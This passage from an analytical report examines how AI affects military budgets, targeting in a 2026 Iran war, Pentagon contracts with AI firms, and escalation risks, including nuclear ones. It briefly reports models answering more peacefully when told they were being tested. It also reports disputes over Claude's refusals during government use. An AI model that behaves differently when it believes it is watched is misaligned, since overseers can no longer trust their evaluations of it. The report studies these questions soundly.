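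The $14.4 billion for defences against uncrewed systems is the item in the request that most clearly responds to what others can do, since these defences would be useless if nobody else had such systems. But an official who wants a larger budget has reason to exaggerate the threat, as the US Air Force did during the missile gap.

### Separating AI from war and alliance pressure

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the same year that chatbots brought AI to wide attention. NATO raised its spending target in 2025. These events affected the same governments within a few years of each other, so a rise in a country's military budget after 2022 isn't enough to tell which of them caused it.

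Researchers could estimate how a rival's new AI-run system affects military spending by comparing two similar countries before and after the rival fields it. Suppose both countries belong to the same alliance and spend 2% of national output on their forces. The rival then deploys AI-run drones that can reach the first country but not the second. A few years later, the first spends 2.9% and the second 2.6%. The war and the alliance's spending target affected both countries, so they probably explain 0.6 points of the first country's 0.9-point increase. The drones could explain the remaining 0.3 points.

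This estimate assumes that without the drones, both countries would have raised spending equally. The assumption fails if the country within reach of the drones is also within reach of the rival's tanks, which is likely. That country may also have expected the drones for years, and if it began arming before they appeared, the comparison would miss that part of its response.

Looking at what each country buys would help researchers check the result. The drones would be a plausible cause if the first country spent its extra money on counter-drone defences, but not if it spent the money on tanks and barracks. Researchers could also compare how countries respond to AI-run drones and to a similar weapon that people steer. Without that comparison, they might attribute to AI an effect that any cheap drone would have had.

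Armed drones have a longer record than newer AI weapons, so researchers can use them to test whether machines that put no pilots at risk lead to more conflict. A cross-country study can count each buyer's military disputes before and after it bought drones, then compare the change with the change in similar countries that bought none. The study needs many countries because disputes are rare. A country that averages one dispute every five years has a 26% chance of two or more in any five-year period, even if drones have no effect.

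Governments buy weapons when they expect trouble, and a larger sample would not solve that problem. Supply also matters, because exporters choose their customers, often from among their allies. People steered most early armed drones remotely, so even a sound result might not hold for weapons that choose their own targets.

Wars may also lead states to buy drones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge it likely that wars involving smaller powers speed up military AI competition, because they show what works in battle and spread it to others. Drone ownership and conflict would then rise together even if drones never caused a dispute. They base this judgement on published research and past cases, and stress that it concerns the direction of the effect, not its size.

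### What holds spending back

Money is the most obvious limit on a military build-up. Britain's military spending fell by 2% in 2025. SIPRI expects the British government to need tax rises or further cuts elsewhere to reach its goal of 3% of national output in the early 2030s, since it considers more borrowing unsustainable. But governments can loosen such limits when they are worried enough. In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1% of national output from its cap on borrowing.

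In the United States, the limit is political as much as financial. McDougall (2026) reports in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that, after the midterm elections, the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee was talking about a cap of $1 trillion. Congress can also withhold funds to demand information. One Senate proposal would hold back some of the autonomous warfare group's funds, and some of the defense secretary's travel budget, until the Pentagon submits overdue reports.

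A government can field more force for the same money by replacing expensive weapons with cheap ones, so a limit on spending does not necessarily limit arms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department would consider giving up some expensive weapons to protect its drone programmes if the reconciliation bill failed (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). Russia has already moved in this direction. In 2025 its military spending grew at the slowest rate since the full-scale invasion, but its use of drones expanded rapidly and partly made up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles.

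Iran's official military spending fell by 5.6% in 2025 after inflation, while its budget for a state company that makes aircraft and drones rose by 50%. If the 50% is not adjusted for inflation, which was 42%, the real increase was about 6%. Iran also pays for some drones and missiles with oil money outside the official budget. A neighbour that looked only at the official total might miss a build-up.

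Official totals can also make a country look stronger than it is. NATO's new target lets members count loosely defined security-related spending worth up to 1.5% of national output, and Italy reportedly tried to include a bridge to Sicily. SIPRI warns that inflated figures could distort how others assess the balance of forces. A human or AI adviser that took them at face value would recommend more arms than the actual threat justifies.

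Cheap drones can also raise spending in the countries defending against them. Benjamin Jensen of CSIS told Task & Purpose that drones costing $100,000 were destroying radars worth millions. The Pentagon's $14.4 billion request for counter-drone defences would extend protection to more than 250 sites. Split evenly across 250 sites, the full amount would be about $58 million per site, enough to buy more than 570 drones at $100,000 each.

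International rules might eventually limit weapons purchases. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reported that experts have two years to produce a text and that governments left open whether it would be legally binding. Governments will therefore set their budgets for the next two years before any rules exist. If the rules ban certain weapons, governments would have less reason to buy them, but if they only require human control over each attack, a state might still be free to buy as many drones as it could afford.

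## AI advice in governments and wars, and the routes to escalation

Governments keep their advice and software secret, so evidence of how they use AI comes mainly from reporters, court cases and a few official announcements. This evidence shows that the United States has used AI to find targets in a large war and has given its military staff language models for secret work, but it does not show that an AI adviser has influenced a decision to start a war.

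### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US commanders relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence on enemy troops, then gives a commander options for striking a target. Officers could ask Maven questions in ordinary language through Anthropic's Claude, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

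Before the war, Maven and Claude generated hundreds of possible targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Post sources cited in News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). US policy requires human oversight of the use of force, but here people were choosing from a list that software had compiled and ranked.

In remarks replayed by Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people took six months to prepare about 1,000 targets before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, while one person had now prepared twice as many in two weeks. That would be more than a thousandfold gain in labour productivity, and Sankar's company sells the system. Kahn and colleagues cite a smaller gain from before the Iran war, when 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the Iraq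 invasion that had needed more than 2,000.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon investigated whether Maven played a part but had not published its findings by late November, so how much the software contributed remains unknown.

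The speed of the strikes has not brought victory. The United States and Israel had hit 13,000 targets after a month, and by July the US commander in the region had reportedly said that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. If so, AI may have distorted their judgement of how quickly force will work, which matters before a war as well as during it. But this is Feldstein's interpretation, and no public record shows what the president's advisers expected or why.

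### Language models on secret networks

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the US military. The contracts, which Biddle (2026) obtained for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, cover logistics, intelligence, "warfighting" and military decision-making. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). The stated purposes were to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and help people make decisions.

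"Decision-making" could mean anything from routing a supply convoy to recommending a first strike. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in a July letter to the Pentagon that the department had told Congress and the public nothing meaningful about how it used these tools or what limits the contracts set. Military staff also have a general AI portal, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to it in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An analyst who uses a chatbot to draft a threat assessment has taken AI advice, even if their superiors don't know.

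The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides what a military may do with a model. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

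A federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The court accepted that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

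The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected the clause asking for this. A government lawyer first confirmed that the clause was in the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. A model that rarely refuses could still advise against an attack, because giving that advice is not a refusal to answer. But it would also plan an attack that another model would refuse to help with.

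### Other governments

Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems recommended targets in Gaza and searched databases of suspected combatants. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data and produce recommendations. Kahn and colleagues describe these systems and add that China, Russia and the United States are experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures, which shortens the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Little else is public about China's trials.

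Foreign ministries already use AI for routine work such as speeches. Britain has been working on AI that plans negotiation scenarios, and the US State Department has been testing its own systems, according to Michigan Public's 2025 report *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* CSIS used Pentagon money to train a model to look for possible ceasefire terms in the Ukraine war, using hundreds of peace treaties and news articles about each side's position. CSIS's other trials went less smoothly. When researchers asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, it produced text about arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs.

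| System | Targets | Intelligence | Whether to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Maven with Claude | Proposed and ranked | Combined and analysed | No public evidence |
| US: models on classified networks | Not disclosed | A stated purpose | Not disclosed |
| Israel: Gospel and Lavender | Proposed | Searched databases | No public evidence |
| Ukraine: Delta, GisArta, Kropyva | Gave recommendations | Combined sensor data | No public evidence |
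| China: command-system trials | Aim to speed up firing | Not disclosed | No public evidence |
| UK: diplomatic trials | None known | None known | Planning of negotiations only |

Most known use is therefore tactical, but this is partly because thousands of air strikes are hard to hide, while AI-written advice in a cabinet paper leaves no public trace.

The line between tactics and strategy is also less clear than it appears in the table. Maven's target list for Iran existed before the war began. A president who sees a ready, ranked list may find an attack easier to imagine and order, even if nobody asked the software whether to attack. Erskine and Miller note that AI already contributes indirectly to decisions about war through intelligence analysis. Contractors working with US special forces have also reportedly tested AI that predicts enemy attacks. Erskine and Miller expect that AI will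 soon give more direct advice on starting wars, but acknowledge that this is speculative.

### Less time to decide

AI has already sped up decisions within a war. Maven reportedly gave senior US commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The claim that this speed will cause escalation between states is still only an argument. Kempkey and colleagues argue that great powers avoided fighting each other over smaller wars during the Cold War partly because leaders had hours to decide. They think AI could shorten that time.

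The best objection is that faster analysis can leave leaders with more time. Suppose a government has 60 minutes' warning of an attack and its staff needs 40 minutes to check the evidence, which leaves the leader 20 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the checking to 10 minutes, the leader has 50. But if the rival also uses AI to prepare its attack less visibly, and the warning shrinks to 25 minutes, the leader has only 15. Leaders gain time only if AI shortens the checking by more than it shortens the warning.

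Leaders can also waste the time they gain. A president who knows that the enemy's staff works faster may feel pressed to respond immediately, even though the military situation doesn't require it.

### False or exaggerated warnings

Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* recounts how early-warning systems mistakenly signalled a nuclear attack several times during the Cold War, and how human judgement prevented a disaster. RYaN showed that a computer can also make weak human reports look like solid evidence. There is no public case of a modern AI adviser bringing a state close to war in this way.

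Even a very accurate adviser would give mostly false warnings, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an enemy prepares a surprise attack on one day in ten years. The adviser detects the preparations 99% of the time and gives a false alarm on only 1% of ordinary days. Over the ten years it would give about 36 false alarms and, almost certainly, one true one, so each warning would have less than a 3% chance of being real.

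Officials might learn to ignore such an adviser, which would be dangerous when one of its warnings was correct. They could also misread its 99% detection rate as a 99% chance of attack.

People give false warnings too, and the national security officials in Friedman's study were especially prone to accepting false claims. That is a strong objection to treating AI as the source of the problem. An AI adviser that reported "a 3% chance of attack" instead of "attack detected" could make a government calmer than its present staff does. But it would need good information, and Stefan Heumann, a German technology policy expert, told Michigan Public that AI won't solve the problem of gathering intelligence on closed societies such as North Korea.

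### Staffs that defer to the machine

Crews of air defence systems have deferred to mistaken automated output, with fatal results. Whether such deference would affect a decision to go to war is still disputed. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders could formally keep control over nuclear weapons while merely endorsing conclusions they can't understand or check. They also warn of "deskilling", in which people who rely on a system gradually lose the ability to do its work themselves.

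They think fluent language models may make this worse, because a leader can mistake a statistical prediction for a considered judgement. But a leader can also trust a human expert too much.

The pace of the strikes on Iran suggests how little time people may have to check targets. After three weeks, US forces were hitting 300 to 500 targets a day. At 500 a day, ten teams working around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target. This is a rough estimate, since some targets had been on lists for a long time and the number of teams is not public.

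Experiments and the record from Gaza give some reason for doubt. West Point cadets followed bad AI advice less often than civilians did, and US experts were less willing to attack when AI had analysed the intelligence. In Gaza, early reports claimed that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve Lavender's suggestions. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the officers were following their army's rules, and better training against automation bias would have changed little.

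### Rivals whose models make the same mistakes

Two governments that consult similar models might misread the same crisis in the same way. Suppose each side's adviser wrongly reports an imminent attack in 5% of crises. When both make this mistake at once, neither government is calm enough to reassure the other. This happens in 1 crisis in 400 if the errors are independent, but in 1 in 20 if both models fail on exactly the same cases.

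The case for this route rests mostly on argument, with a little evidence from simulations. All eight models in the nuclear benchmark, American and Chinese, favoured covert sabotage of other states' nuclear programmes, so models from rival countries can share a tendency. But two sides using the same model can also both be cautious, since the most restrained of Payne's games was the one in which GPT-5.2 played against itself.

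The United States and China are also unlikely to use the same models or the same secret files. Even if their AI advisers made the same error, both might underestimate hostility rather than exaggerate it. A crisis might then pass quietly, or one side might be unprepared for a real attack. A researcher could measure the risk of shared false alarms by giving models from both countries matching files, each written from one side's viewpoint, and counting how often both wrongly predict an attack.

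### Automated forces that react to each other

An automated system could start a fight before any adviser or leader is involved. Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which underwater drones from two countries meet and one fires a warning shot. A human captain would probably recognise it, but the other drone can't interpret it, and the encounter escalates. Automated responses to cyberattacks could interact in a similar way.

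No known war has begun this way, and the claim that one could is based on argument. One objection is that governments can still stop. A clash between unmanned vessels kills nobody, and two governments that want peace can treat it as an accident. Doing so may be harder if people die, since US experts were more willing to retaliate for a fatal accident when it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon.

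AI advisers could matter at this second stage. If a government asks one whether the rival's drone fired on purpose, the answer will depend on data that may come from the same malfunctioning system. An adviser with a separate source, such as a ship's crew or a satellite, would be more useful than a more advanced model with only that data.

### Retaliatory forces that look vulnerable

A state with nuclear weapons can wait out a crisis if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack. Erskine and Miller list several ways AI could weaken that confidence. Constant surveillance and fast analysis could expose mobile missile launchers, better ocean sensors could reveal submarines, and cyberattacks could block the order to launch.

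Suppose a country has 40 mobile launchers and thinks ten must survive an attack to deter its rival. If the rival had a 10% chance of finding and destroying each one, 36 would survive on average. If the chance were 90%, only four would. The country may not know which figure is closer to the truth. In peacetime it could build more launchers, although at 90% it would need 100 to keep ten. In a crisis it might fire the launchers it has before they could be destroyed.

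People have argued that this danger exists, but no one has observed it. Erskine and Miller think AI is unlikely to make disarming attacks possible for the foreseeable future, which agrees with Fearon's view of AGI. But they worry that it could create enough uncertainty to frighten leaders. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that nuclear states have begun to account for threats from advanced conventional weapons in their nuclear doctrines. Some of this worry therefore exists even without AI.

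Khamenei was killed on the first day of the Iran war. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but a nuclear-armed ruler who watched the attack might fear dying before giving the order to retaliate. The Soviet Union built its Dead Hand retaliation system because of the same fear. Such a ruler could give more officers the authority to launch or automate part of the response, and either step would raise the risk of a mistaken launch.

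The danger also varies between countries. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that nobody can judge AI's risks in nuclear command without considering a state's forces, plans and command arrangements. A country with many hidden submarines has less to fear than one with a few launchers near its border.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form, leaving out Israel and North Korea. Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements, which differ in important ways:

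- The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated the core of this in May 2026.
- China joined the United States in November 2024 in affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Russia reported in 2026 that human judgement plays a decisive role, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them.
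- India promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control.
- Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it.

These promises mainly address machines that launch weapons by themselves and do much less about AI advice. A president who orders a strike after reading a mistaken AI assessment is fully "in the loop". The American, British and French promise also covers "informing" decisions, but it requires only that people be involved in preparing the information, which they could still do with AI.

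The nuclear states have no agreed definitions and no way to enforce the promises. Inspectors would struggle to verify what software a command centre runs. A government might also gain by breaking its word, because British MPs and members of the public took automated threats seriously. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a formal, ideally binding commitment and technical talks on automated "firebreaks". On 4 December 2026, the 75 states in the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control, but all nine nuclear states stayed away from the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

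Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, made a broader agreement in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people would always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI would not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer, referring to keeping AI "under human control". Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

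International rules mostly do not cover AI advice on whether to fight. Erskine and Miller call this a blind spot, since negotiators have concentrated on weapons and battlefield targeting. However, a non-binding document that 61 states supported in 2024 mentions the risk that AI could lower the threshold for conflict. States are unlikely to let outsiders inspect how they decide whether to fight, so most safeguards on AI advice will have to come from the governments that use it.

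### Safeguards on the advice itself

Testing a model before adopting it is the most obvious safeguard. In an early CSIS test, GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while some other models chose escalation up to 45% of the time. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told Michigan Public that governments can't use off-the-shelf models without first assessing their patterns. A ministry that skipped this step could unknowingly adopt a much more hawkish model.

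A test is informative only if it covers the system officials will use. A military version with fewer refusals may behave differently from the public model researchers examined, and an update can change either one. Models also gave more peaceful answers when Chupilkin told them they were being tested. Governments therefore need to keep checking these systems after adopting them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Checking strategic advice would mean recording each forecast and comparing it with what happened.

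The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that leaders making nuclear decisions should, at a minimum, know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge their assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard them. The first condition is hard to meet because if five agencies use AI and a sixth merges their reports, the final version may not show which sentences a person wrote. The last condition fails in the crises with the shortest warning times, when leaders don't have enough time to disregard an AI assessment.

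Officials can also ask the same question many times in different words. If a model gives bad advice at random in 20% of runs, the majority of five independent runs will give bad advice only about 6% of the time. Repetition does not help against an error that the model makes every time, or a false report included in all five prompts. No government appears to have announced that it requires repeated runs, although they would cost little.

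A further safeguard would require the adviser to argue the rival's case. Before a government buys missiles, for example, the adviser could write the memo that the rival's defence minister would receive about the purchase, including the most alarming reasonable interpretation. This would make the security dilemma explicit by showing how a purchase meant for defence could look like a threat. No public evidence shows that a government requires this either. Simulated debates between older models were shallow and too agreeable, so human specialists on the rival would have to judge whether the memo was realistic. Even a good memo could mislead if the rival was planning an attack, because an aggressor can claim to feel threatened as convincingly as a state that is actually afraid.
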